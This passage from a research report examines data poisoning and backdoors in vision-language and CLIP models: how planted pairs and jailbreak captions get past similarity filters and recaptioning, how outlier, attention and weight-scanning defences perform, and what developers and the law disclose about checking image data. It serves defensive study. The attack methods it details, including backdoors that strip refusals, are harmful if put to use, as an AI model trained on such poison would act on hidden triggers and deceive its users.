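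Attackers can also compensate for a filter by planting more pairs. If the filter catches 90%, someone who wants 300 pairs to survive has to plant 3,000. This makes little difference to an attacker who can cheaply buy thousands of addresses in LAION-400M, but it matters more in CC-3M, where even $1,000 might not have bought that many.

### Comparing each image with its caption

A CLIP similarity filter, like the one used for LAION's datasets, is likely to drop a pair with a plainly false caption.

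Tao and colleagues report that 78% of the poisoned pairs they tested passed a CLIP filter with a threshold of 0.3. For this test, they put the picture's true caption after the jailbreak text. The combined text's similarity score was on average only 0.028 lower than that of the true caption alone. The 78% figure does not cover the pairs behind their main results, in which the jailbreak text replaced the caption completely.

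The next table shows how well each version of the attack worked when 1% of the training set was poisoned.

| Caption in the poisoned pair | Success with role-play text | Success with fiction text | Share passing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak text only | 83.5% | 28.1% | Not reported |
| True caption, then jailbreak text | 48.6% | 22.0% | Not reported |
| Jailbreak text, then true caption | 17.1% | 3.7% | 78% |

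The original model gave harmful answers to 21.6% of the questions without any attack, and the version of the attack that passed the filter produced harmful answers less often than that. The strong version uses a caption unrelated to the picture, so it would probably fail the filter much more often. The test therefore does not show that a similarity filter misses a working attack.

The version in the middle row, which puts the true caption first, may be more dangerous. CLIP's text encoder processes at most 77 tokens, and the true captions in this dataset average 230, so it would often process none of the jailbreak text. The pair would then probably score as well as a clean one. Developers could avoid this by splitting long captions and checking every part.

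A similarity filter also has trouble with altered images, and the one Shan and colleagues tested missed more than half of the Nightshade pairs.

### Looking for outliers

Huang's team first trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data, including the poisoned pairs. The poisoned images share a trigger, so the model places them close together and far from ordinary images. The team then measures how isolated each image is within random batches of 2,048 pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch contains an average of 0.2 poisoned images, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch and its nearest neighbours are all clean and far away.

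One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares an image's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

score of image q = average of d(q) / d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o

Here d(x) is the distance from x to its 16th-nearest neighbour. An image in a typical region scores about 1. If a poisoned image has a distance of 0.9 and each of its neighbours has a distance of 0.6 (invented numbers), it scores 1.5.

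The method worked very well against the patch backdoor. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned pairs flagged only 0.25% of the clean ones. In the example of 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, these rates would leave 15 poisoned pairs and remove about 7,500 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

The same method did worse when the attacker put the patch only on images whose captions already named the target, and had to flag 11% of the clean pairs to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. This version of the attack would suit someone who buys expired domains and can't change the captions. It succeeded 95% of the time at a poison rate of 0.07%.

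Detection also depends on the encoder. With ViT-B-16, a transformer, the false-alarm rate for the ordinary patch rose to 23%, though the poison rate was also higher, at 0.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with ResNet-50, then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

To test the filter as a defence, they removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a related measure and trained a new model from scratch. Most backdoors then worked less than 1% of the time. The exceptions were a trigger that imitates a photo-editing filter, at 9.6%, and an attack that used three triggers with different targets, at 15%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 17.0% to 16.2% in the patch experiment. Many of the removed pairs were useless anyway, such as those with a placeholder in place of an image that was no longer available.

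Some attacks could be stopped by removing less than 10% of the data. Removing 1% was enough for the patch backdoor, and about 5% for most others. A developer would not know which attack to expect, so removing 5% to 10% is more realistic.

According to the paper's summary, the method can clean a dataset of this size in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. That excludes training the first model, which took about 100 processor-hours, and the developer then has to train again on the cleaned data. For a dataset as large as LAION-400M, the extra training run would be the main expense.

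The largest detection tests used CC12M and RedCaps, two datasets of about 12 million pairs each. On CC12M, the method scored a random poisoned pair higher than a random clean pair 99.5% of the time for the ordinary patch, and about 90% of the time when the captions already named the target. On RedCaps, the figures were about 94% and 89%. The team does not appear to have retrained models on cleaned versions of these larger datasets.

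The method depends on poison being rare. When the team poisoned 10% of the data, each batch contained about 205 poisoned images, which could serve as one another's neighbours. With 16 neighbours, the score ranked a poisoned pair above a clean one only 63% of the time, but this improved when the team raised the number to 256. Poisoning 10% of a web dataset would be very expensive, but a contributor might manage it in a small fine-tuning set.

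### Duplicates and accidental backdoors

Some attacks repeat the same picture many times, as Carlini and colleagues did in their LAION-400M experiment. A developer who removed duplicates would have kept only one copy, probably too few for the attack to work. An attacker could crop or recolour each copy, and a developer could respond by removing images with very similar embeddings. Deduplication does much less against a patch backdoor, where the pictures share only the patch.

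Repeated pictures can also cause problems without an attacker. Among the highest-scoring outliers in CC-3M, Huang's team found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These pictures made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poison rate of the main backdoor experiment.

The team suspected that models had learned this picture as a backdoor. They used an optimisation method to recover a cake-like pattern and placed it on unrelated images. Their own model then matched 92% of the images to the cake caption, and a public OpenCLIP model matched 99%.

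An optimised pattern can sometimes fool a model that has no backdoor, so the team repeated the procedure with "great white shark" as the target. Those patterns worked 45% and 13% of the time. This supports the idea of an accidental backdoor. The comparison is imperfect because the cake search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values.

### Checking examples with another model

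Developers can also ask a second model to judge whether a caption looks harmful or out of place. Tao and colleagues tried a reward model, which scores text by how much people are likely to approve of it. Clean captions scored between −2.55 and 7.73. Captions with the role-play jailbreak scored between −4.10 and 0.11, and those with the fiction jailbreak between −2.96 and 1.54. A cut-off low enough to keep every clean caption would also have kept some poisoned ones.

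Even a much better detector could miss something. Tao and colleagues calculate the chance that a detector with a 99% success rate would miss at least one of 100 poisoned pairs:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

They consider even one miss a serious risk, because a single poisoned image was sometimes enough in their experiments. But the calculation assumes the misses are independent. If the poisoned captions all contain the same jailbreak text, a detector is more likely to catch nearly all of them or almost none.

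For fine-tuning data, the model under training can itself provide the evidence. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a method that first fine-tunes the model on the untrusted examples and then runs it on the same examples again. It records how the model spreads its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the answer. A trigger tends to draw the attention to a few parts of the image, which lowers its entropy:

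entropy = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + …)

Each *a* is the share of attention that one image token receives. If four tokens get 25% each, the entropy is 1.39. If one gets 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.17. The method removes examples with abnormally low entropy and needs no trusted data for comparison. *TCAP* (2026) also uses attention patterns to find poisoned fine-tuning examples without labels. Both methods require the developer to fine-tune twice.

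### Replacing the captions

Recaptioning removes planted captions because a model writes new ones from the pictures. If an attacker labels a picture of a dog as a cake, the captioning model will normally describe it as a dog. Recaptioning would also replace jailbreak text like that used by Tao and colleagues. If someone buys an expired domain and swaps a picture hosted there, recaptioning after the download gives the new picture an accurate description.

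This protection is weaker if the captioning model also reads the original web text, as it did for Qwen3-VL. It does not cover fine-tuning examples in which the attacker supplies a request and an answer, unless the developer rewrites those too. It also does little against Nightshade, which relies on truthful captions.

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that an attacker can use the captioning model to produce the poison. They slightly altered a picture of one thing, such as a statue, so that the captioning model described something else, such as a cat. The method resembles Nightshade's but targets the features that the captioning model extracts, rather than those of the image generator.

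The developer then trains an image generator on an image of a statue captioned "cat", as if the attacker had written the false caption by hand.

The attack fooled three open captioning models (LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM) with about 72% of the altered pictures from one collection and 91% from another. The team then fine-tuned image generators on 12,500 pairs, including 125 mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts. The generators failed to draw the requested concept in 88% to 99% of tests, compared with about 9% for an unpoisoned generator.

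These were heavily poisoned training sets:

125 × 25 / 12,500 = 25%

In a training run from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, the share was 2.5% and the failure rate was 97%. The results show that recaptioning can pass on poison, but not how well the attack would work at the much lower rates researchers have studied in web data.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Wu's team tried to stop their own attack by changing the pictures before captioning them and by filtering the finished pairs. They then redesigned the attack to get past JPEG compression, a standard way of shrinking image files, and the CLIP similarity filter. The first three rows of the table show the share of altered pictures that still got the wrong caption, and the last row shows the share of poisoned pairs that survived a filter set to discard 5% of clean pairs.

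| Defence | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% |
| CLIP similarity filter | 0% | 94% |

The redesigned attack made each picture's CLIP features match the false caption, so the filter caught only 6% of the poisoned pairs, about the same as its false-alarm rate. The team chose the four pairs of concepts it tested because the original attack worked best on them, so the average attacker might do less well. The team also assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the developer's defences work.

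Developers could use several captioning models instead of one. When researchers used three and always picked the caption with the highest CLIP score, the redesigned attack succeeded for 99% of the pictures, because the attacker had optimised for that score. Choosing among the captions more randomly lowered the success rate to 38%, but the poisoned generator still failed 60% of the time.

A stronger defence, DiffPure, uses an image generator to redraw each picture. It reduced mislabelling to 1.7%, but it also made the captions less accurate. Under a common CLIP filter, the developer would then have to discard more than a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card. At that speed, cleaning 400 million would take:

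26 × 400,000,000 / 50,000 = 208,000 days, or about 570 years on one card

Keeping the captioning model private offers some protection. Altered pictures designed for one model fooled others less than 1% of the time, but Wu and colleagues raised that rate by optimising each picture against eight public image encoders at once. Their pictures fooled Microsoft's commercial captioning service 42% of the time and Google's 45%. An attacker can test pictures on such services for $0.60 to $1.50 per thousand captions and plant only the ones that work. The team reported the weakness to both companies.

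All of these tests used image generators. A vision-language model trained on the same false captions might also learn the wrong associations, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether this could affect its refusals or a safety filter.

### Training methods that resist poison

Some developers may prefer to keep suspicious data and limit what the model learns from it. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP do this for contrastive training. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RoCLIP as re-pairing images and captions during training. At intervals, it matches each image with the closest caption in a random pool instead of its own caption, so the model has fewer chances to memorise a planted pair.

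SafeCLIP first trains its image and text encoders separately, comparing images with images and texts with texts. It then makes one pass over the image-caption pairs at a low learning rate and divides them into safe and risky sets. It trains normally on the safe pairs but doesn't match images to their captions in the risky set.

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with their own filter. The table shows attack success rates on CC-3M with ResNet-50. The last row gives accuracy on ordinary images in the patch experiment.

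| Attack | Ordinary training | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Remove 10%, then train normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, captions already name the target | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Photo-editing filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| One chosen picture | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 17.0% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

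Both methods stopped the simple patch but not the blended picture. RoCLIP also reduced the model's accuracy by about a quarter. The row for one chosen picture appears to involve only one randomly selected picture, so its figures, which look worst, each reflect a single success or failure and are not reliable rates.

The team had an interest in showing that their filter was better, and the makers of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP might have chosen different settings. Developers can also combine the approaches. When Huang and colleagues filtered the data and then added a training objective that compares images with other images, no attack in the table succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, and accuracy rose to about 17.5%.

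### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't inspect its training data but can examine its weights. Wang's team built AMDET, a scanner for text encoders such as CLIP's. They found that a trigger word in a backdoored encoder draws attention away from the rest of the sentence, so the embeddings of all the words become unusually similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in their examples.

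AMDET inserts an artificial embedding near the start of some ordinary sentences and adjusts it to make the other embeddings as similar as possible and to produce other signs of a backdoor. If it finds an embedding that has these effects, the model may have a backdoor. AMDET uses this method because there are too many combinations of possible trigger words to try one by one.

The scan takes about five minutes on a consumer graphics card. In a test with 3,600 models, some backdoored and some not, it reached an F1 score of 89.9%. This measure combines the share of backdoored models that the scanner finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The second share would be lower in practice if few published models have backdoors. Suppose that 1% do, and that the scanner is right about 90% of both kinds:

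0.9 × 1% / (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99%) ≈ 8% of alarms correct

The scanner also found natural features in OpenAI's original CLIP that behaved like backdoors, although nobody had planted them. Wang and colleagues added a step to tell these apart from deliberate backdoors. An accidental backdoor like the birthday cake could still cause errors for users, so it isn't always right to ignore it.

AMDET searches only for text triggers and assumes one fixed trigger that works on any input. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier scanner called DECREE performs well on image encoders. Neither result shows that a developer could reliably scan a complete vision-language model for a trigger hidden in pictures.

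### Cleaning images when a user submits them

The last chance to stop a backdoor is when someone uses the model. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image cleaning, such as blurring or rotating the picture, weakened backdoors in CLIP but had little effect on those in LLaVA. Evening out LLaVA's attention across the image removed the backdoor, even with the trigger still in the picture.

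Their method, CleanSight, looks for images that draw attention away from the user's words. In some of the model's middle layers, it computes a ratio for each attention head, one of the parallel units that distribute attention:

ratio = attention on image tokens / attention on the words of the request

CleanSight compares these ratios with those from a small set of clean examples. If they differ too much, it stops the later layers from using the image tokens that received the most attention. The model still answers the request using the rest of the image, so a false alarm does not cause a refusal.

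The main experiments in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* used 3,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them poisoned, which is far more than most outsiders could plant. The paper's supplement reports tests at lower rates. With 1% of the examples poisoned, or 30 examples, the defence cut the success rate of a patch backdoor in LLaVA from 100% to 0%. The success rates of two less visible triggers fell from 87.5% to 2.7% and from 57.0% to 2.3%. With 0.1% poisoned, or three examples, none of the backdoors worked even without the defence.

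CleanSight wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of clean images in those tests. It also stopped all three kinds of trigger in Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models' scores on questions about clean images usually fell by about a point or less, though one fell by 2.6 points.

The researchers also tested CleanSight against attackers who trained the model to hide the unusual attention. The most successful attacker got the planted answer only 7.4% of the time. These attackers controlled the fine-tuning but could not change the rest of the model, which the researchers assume is the official version.

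*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, which Rong, Huang and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, describes a defense for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. The provider runs each request twice, once as written and once with every word replaced by a random one. A normal model should give a different and less confident answer to the nonsense version. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model tends to repeat the same answer with the same confidence. The method flags a request if the two answers share a phrase and the model's confidence barely changes.

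With 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, this method cut the success rates of two backdoors from 91–100% to at most 0.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Three image-cleaning methods left the same backdoors working at least 69% of the time. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks triggered by a patch still succeeded 4.8% of the time, and those triggered by a blended picture 1.7%. When the attacker trained the model to vary the wording of its planted answer, up to 4.5% of attacks still succeeded.

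Rong and colleagues say the method needs no access to the model's parameters, but it does need the model's output probabilities, which a fine-tuning provider has and an ordinary user may not. Running each request twice also adds computation.

Neither team appears to have tested its method on backdoors that remove refusals, a gap that matters for safety. The tests planted a fixed phrase, such as "I can't answer this question", which the model could produce without reading the request. A model whose refusals have been removed must still read a harmful request to answer it, so its attention might stay closer to normal, and its answer would probably change if random words replaced the request.

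### What each defence assumes

Designers of newer attacks test them against published defences, and *BadCLIP++* (February 2026) reports defeating many of them. The table compares the main defences by the conditions they need and the scale of their tests against known poison.

| Defence | Stage | What it assumes | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity filter | Before training | The attacker has not altered the image to match a false caption | 12,500 pairs (Wu and colleagues) |
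| Outlier detection | Before the final training run | Poison is rare, and the developer can afford to train an extra model | About 12 million pairs for detection; 2.3 million with retraining (Huang and colleagues) |
| Recaptioning | Before training | The captioning model describes the images correctly and ignores planted text | About 500,000 pairs, with altered images (Wu and colleagues) |
| RoCLIP and SafeCLIP | During training | The developer controls contrastive training from the start | 2.3 million pairs (Huang and colleagues) |
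| AMDET | After training | The user has the weights, and the trigger is a fixed piece of text | 3,600 text encoders and related models (Wang and colleagues) |
| CleanSight | In use | The base model is genuine, and the defender has some clean examples and can change the model's attention | Models of up to 32 billion parameters (*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*) |
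| Random-word test | In use | The planted answer does not depend on the request, and the defender can see answer probabilities | Models of up to 8 billion parameters (Rong and colleagues) |

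## How do AI developers check the image data they train on?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba all report filtering their training data, but none discloses in its main public account of that data whether it verifies downloaded pictures or checks for poisoned data. The best documented check is comparing pictures with lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Such searches have found abuse images in LAION-5B, in data Amazon collected for its models, and in a dataset for nudity detectors. They can't find a newly made poisoned picture, because it isn't on any list. Laws in the EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries would probably not expose a poisoned source.

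### What five developers disclose

The EU requires developers of general-purpose AI models to summarise their training data on a standard form. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and its later releases. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark. Alibaba describes its data in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

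In the last column of the table, an integrity check means checking a picture against a hash made when it was collected. "Not disclosed" means the developer does not mention the check in its summary or, for Alibaba, in the report's data sections.

| Developer and model | Sources of training data | General filters | Removal of illegal images | Integrity checks or poisoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
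| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Web crawl, public datasets, licensed and private datasets, synthetic data, users (text only) | Not disclosed | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Web crawl, public datasets, partners, private datasets, users, synthetic data | Quality and safety filters, deduplication | Measures that "may include" hash matching and classifiers | Not disclosed |
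| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Web crawl, public and private datasets, users, synthetic data | Quality and safety filters, deduplication | Filtering that "may" cover child sexual abuse material | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Web crawl, public and licensed data, Facebook and Instagram, synthetic data | Cleaning, filtering, summarisation, ratings | Unspecified "proactive measures" | Not disclosed |
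| Alibaba, Qwen3-VL | Websites, open datasets, in-house collections, synthetic data | Recaptioning, deduplication, quality filters | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

An outsider could poison several of these sources. OpenAI's crawler collects pictures with their captions and alt-text, and the company also uses image-text datasets that others have published. Anthropic's public sources include "some image and caption datasets". Both companies trained on more than a billion images, but neither names the image datasets, so outsiders can't tell whether they include URL-indexed ones such as LAION's.

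OpenAI says its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. Some of that data therefore probably came from an archive that someone else compiled, so OpenAI could not have hashed those images when the archive's makers first saved them.

Meta trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It hosts those images itself, so nobody can replace them by buying an expired domain, but anyone with an account can post new ones. OpenAI may also train on its users' images, depending on their settings. Anthropic reports using only text from its users, so an attacker could not plant images in Claude Opus 5's training data by submitting them as a user.

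Outside workers are another possible source of poisoned data. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports hiring people through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. Its account of these platforms covers pay and working conditions, but not whether anyone checks the workers' work for tampering. This matters for images because Claude Opus 5's image data includes preference data for reinforcement learning, and Jian and Yang showed that attackers can poison image preference data even when every label is correct.

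According to the system card, Anthropic used "deduplication and classification" to filter its data and carries out due diligence on it. The card has long sections on cyberattacks, deception and malicious instructions hidden in web pages, but no heading in its table of contents mentions backdoors or poisoned data. The headings under "Training data review" concern the model's behaviour during training, such as cheating on tasks.

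### Vague wording and unreported checks

Some of the companies' statements do not commit them to anything. OpenAI said its measures "may include" hash matching, which would be accurate whether it had checked every picture, some of them or none. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google wrote that it filtered harmful content "on a case-by-case basis" but did not explain how it chose the cases. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on openness, marked Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". This was partly because Google had introduced its description with "for example", so readers could not tell whether it was complete.

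A developer may also run a check without reporting it. According to NewsX, an Indian news outlet, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all scan their training data for child sexual abuse material. Yet neither Anthropic nor Meta mentions such scans in its summary. If they left out a check that would reflect well on them, they may also have left out checks for poisoned data.

Anthropic has expertise in data poisoning. Its researchers worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of every size tested. They may have applied what they learned to Claude's training data, but there is no public evidence either way.

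### Alibaba's more detailed account

Ordinary cleaning might remove some poisoned data, judging by what Alibaba has published about Qwen3-VL. Alibaba rewrote the captions of its web pictures, then removed duplicates by comparing only the new captions. Carlini and colleagues' attack on LAION-400M paired one picture with 1,000 different captions. A model that could see the picture would probably write similar captions for many of the copies, and deduplication would then remove most of them. It would do much less against a patch backdoor, in which the attacker puts the same patch on many unrelated pictures.

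The team also grouped its pictures by their visual embeddings and added data to regions with few examples, which could help an attacker. Huang and colleagues found that isolated images are the most likely to carry a backdoor. A picture may be isolated because it shows a rare subject that the model needs to learn, or because someone planted it. Developers will tend to keep such pictures if they want broad coverage and remove them if they are worried about poison.

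Alibaba filtered its fine-tuning data more strictly. The team drew on open-source datasets and web resources to build a set of about 1.2 million examples, two thirds of which include images or video. An earlier Qwen model screened the requests. The team then discarded answers that could generate harmful content and used other models to score the rest for correctness and helpfulness. This filtering should catch many examples that pair a harmful request with a compliant answer, the kind that removed refusals in *BackdoorVLM*. It would be less reliable against examples that look correct and harmless, such as Jian and Yang's.

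### Public image lists are still in use

Developers of smaller models tend to name their sources, which shows that the datasets Carlini and colleagues studied remain in use. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes an open vision-language model trained partly on LAION-2B and COYO. Its developers removed mismatched pairs with CLIP and rewrote the remaining captions more fluently while keeping their facts. The rewriting could also preserve a false claim that an attacker had put in a caption.

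*TuringViT* (2026) describes an image encoder whose developers started with DataComp-1B and LAION-2B. They removed low-quality pictures, generated several captions for each of the others and chose between them with a score:

score = fit + α × detail

Fit measures how well a caption matches its own picture and distinguishes that picture from others, detail measures how informative the text is, and α sets the balance between the two. The method resembles picking the caption with the highest CLIP score, a defence that Wu and colleagues defeated. Nobody appears to have attacked the *TuringViT* score, which is different, but a high score alone is weak evidence that a caption is true.

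*Xuanwu* (2026), which describes a model for online content platforms, lists LAION-5B among its data sources. The developers removed misshapen and mostly blank pictures and, for some of the data, used a safety model to block sexual and other prohibited material. They don't specify whether they used the original LAION-5B, which LAION withdrew in 2023, or the cleaned version. Someone who downloaded the original before the withdrawal could still be using it.

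Open datasets can also name the websites their pictures come from. *DanQing* (2026) introduces a collection of about 100 million Chinese image-text pairs and lists its 40 largest source domains. The largest, an image server belonging to Alibaba, supplied 3.56% of the pictures, and the top ten together supplied about 12%. The tenth supplied 0.39%, so the other 30 cannot have supplied more than that each:

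12% + 30 × 0.39% ≈ 24%

At least three quarters of the pictures therefore came from domains not on the list. The list also includes the domains of large sites such as Baidu and Bing, whose owners are unlikely to let the registrations lapse.

### How hash lists exposed illegal images in LAION-5B

Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of abuse images they have already identified. A developer can hash its own pictures and look for matches, without anyone having to view the images or exchange copies. A match is the reason to remove a picture, unlike in an integrity check, where the reason is a mismatch.

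The best-known search of this kind was by the Stanford Internet Observatory. *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the group found known child abuse images in LAION-5B, mainly with hashing tools such as PhotoDNA. The images came from many places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. The researchers reported the images' web addresses to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection so that the source images could be taken down.

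Tech Newsday's *Scraped images of sexually abused children found in AI training database* (2023) dates the report to 20 December 2023 and reports thousands of images. 404 Media found that someone from LAION had earlier told a researcher they had tried to remove illegal material, but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out."

LAION withdrew the dataset that month and released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It worked with the Stanford group, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. According to 404 Media, LAION removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with its partners' lists. That is a tiny share of the original 5.85 billion pairs:

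2,236 / 5.85 billion ≈ 0.00004%, or about one in 2.6 million

In Carlini and colleagues' attack on LAION-400M, the copies of each planted picture made up 0.00025% of the dataset, about six times the share of files found by hash matching. Hash matching can therefore find files that are rarer than the poison in a successful attack, but only if someone has already identified those files.

LAION made a similarly limited claim about the new release. Its scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, described the dataset as cleaned of links to suspected material known to two of the partners. It could still link to abuse images that neither organisation had seen.

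### Amazon's million matches

The largest reported finds since then came from Amazon, which told US Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that it had detected 1,098,047 instances of possible child sexual abuse material in 2025. Amazon scans public web data before using it to build models, and says it removed all of this material before training and reported it to NCMEC.

These reports changed the national statistics. NCMEC received 67,000 reports related to AI in 2024, according to Stanford CIS, Stanford Law School's internet research centre. It received more than a million in 2025, and Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* attributes the "vast majority" to Amazon. Stanford CIS explains that every one of Amazon's hundreds of thousands of reports came from a match with a known image of a real victim, although the figures looked like a surge in AI-generated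 abuse images.

NewsX notes that Amazon reported far more cases than its competitors. Amazon may have collected more pictures, scanned them at an earlier stage or counted repeated copies, so its data was not necessarily worse. The number of cases that become public depends heavily on who searches and how they count. The same is true of data poisoning, which has no comparable reporting system.

Child safety officials quoted in Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) complained that Amazon had not told them where the images came from, which could keep police from finding perpetrators and protecting victims. Knowing the source would also matter after a poisoning attack. Engadget reports that Amazon would say only that the material came from outside sources. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that it would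 not have the information to make its reports actionable.

A developer who found one poisoned picture would likewise need a record of its source to find the attacker's others.

Hash lists also help only if someone checks the data against them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child sexual abuse images in the NudeNet dataset more than six years after it became available. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that more than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims. The charity then sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which distributed the dataset, according to Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025).

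Matching images against a list of known files suits abuse images because the same files circulate for years, so developers can use a list made from old cases to find new copies. But a poisoner can make new pictures for every attack. There appears to be no shared list of known poisoned images, and one would help only against attackers who reused old files.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, shortly after the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) set out the summary's format. Enforcement began a year later.

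Few developers met the requirement at first. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the think tank Open Future complained that after the requirement took effect, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief notes on their data. All three have since published summaries. In early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab could not find any. The lab reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance and that companies risk fines.

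The lab grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. The method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The table lists the grades for the four summaries described above and three others.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
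| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| FIBO (Bria AI) | B+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |

FIBO is an image generator, so a developer of image models can evidently write a useful summary. The lab lists no summary for any of Alibaba's Qwen models, but it does not list their summaries as missing either.

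California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that people in the state can use, and requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, when the data was collected, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified it. The question about cleaning is closer to data security than most of the EU form, but a developer could presumably answer that it filtered for quality and safety.

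### Would a summary reveal a poisoned source?

A summary under either law would probably not reveal a poisoned source, partly because the laws have other purposes. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the EU summary as a way to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The form has sections on copyright opt-outs and illegal content, but none on security. A poisoned picture of a dog is usually legal, so the section on illegal content would not cover it.

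Developers could still report hash checks or poisoning tests in an optional box for other information about data processing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta marked the box as not applicable, and Google left it blank.

The list of websites that supplied the most data is the most useful part of the form for tracing poisoned data, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as a requirement. But in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled. OpenAI gives categories such as "academic, research, patent" repositories. Anthropic names top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net, which cover much of the web.

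Even a complete list of a dataset's biggest image sources might leave out the attacker's website. LAION-400M's domains supplied an average of about 73 pictures each, while the tenth-largest source in *DanQing* supplied about 393,000. A list would have to be very long to include the small, forgotten sites whose domains are for sale, and an attacker could spread planted copies over several of them.

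The form also asks for the names of large public datasets, which could help if someone else discovers an attack. If researchers found poison in LAION-2B, users of MiniCPM-V 4.5 could see that the model might be affected, because its developers name that dataset. Users of Claude or GPT-6 Astra could not tell whether their model was affected, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't name their image datasets. Both companies name Common Crawl, but the AI Accountability Lab points out that most developers who name it don't specify which of its dated versions they used. Without that detail, an outsider who found poisoned pages in one version would not know whether a model had trained on it.

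### Why developers keep their sources secret

The usual reasons for withholding training data are privacy, copyright and trade secrets. In *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024), Open Future argues that secrecy often protects AI companies from scrutiny and competition. It accepts that developers can't share all of their data, but argues that this makes describing the data more important. It also argues that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information that people have a legitimate reason to see.

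Secrecy also has a security benefit. If a developer planned to download its images again, publishing every address it had crawled would help attackers choose which expired domains to buy. Wu and colleagues' attack worked best when they knew the defence, which suggests that publishing exact filter settings would also help attackers.

These arguments justify withholding web addresses and filter settings, but they don't justify withholding whether the data was checked. Without naming any website or revealing how its filters work, a developer could disclose whether it verifies hashes, records each picture's source and tests finished models for backdoors.
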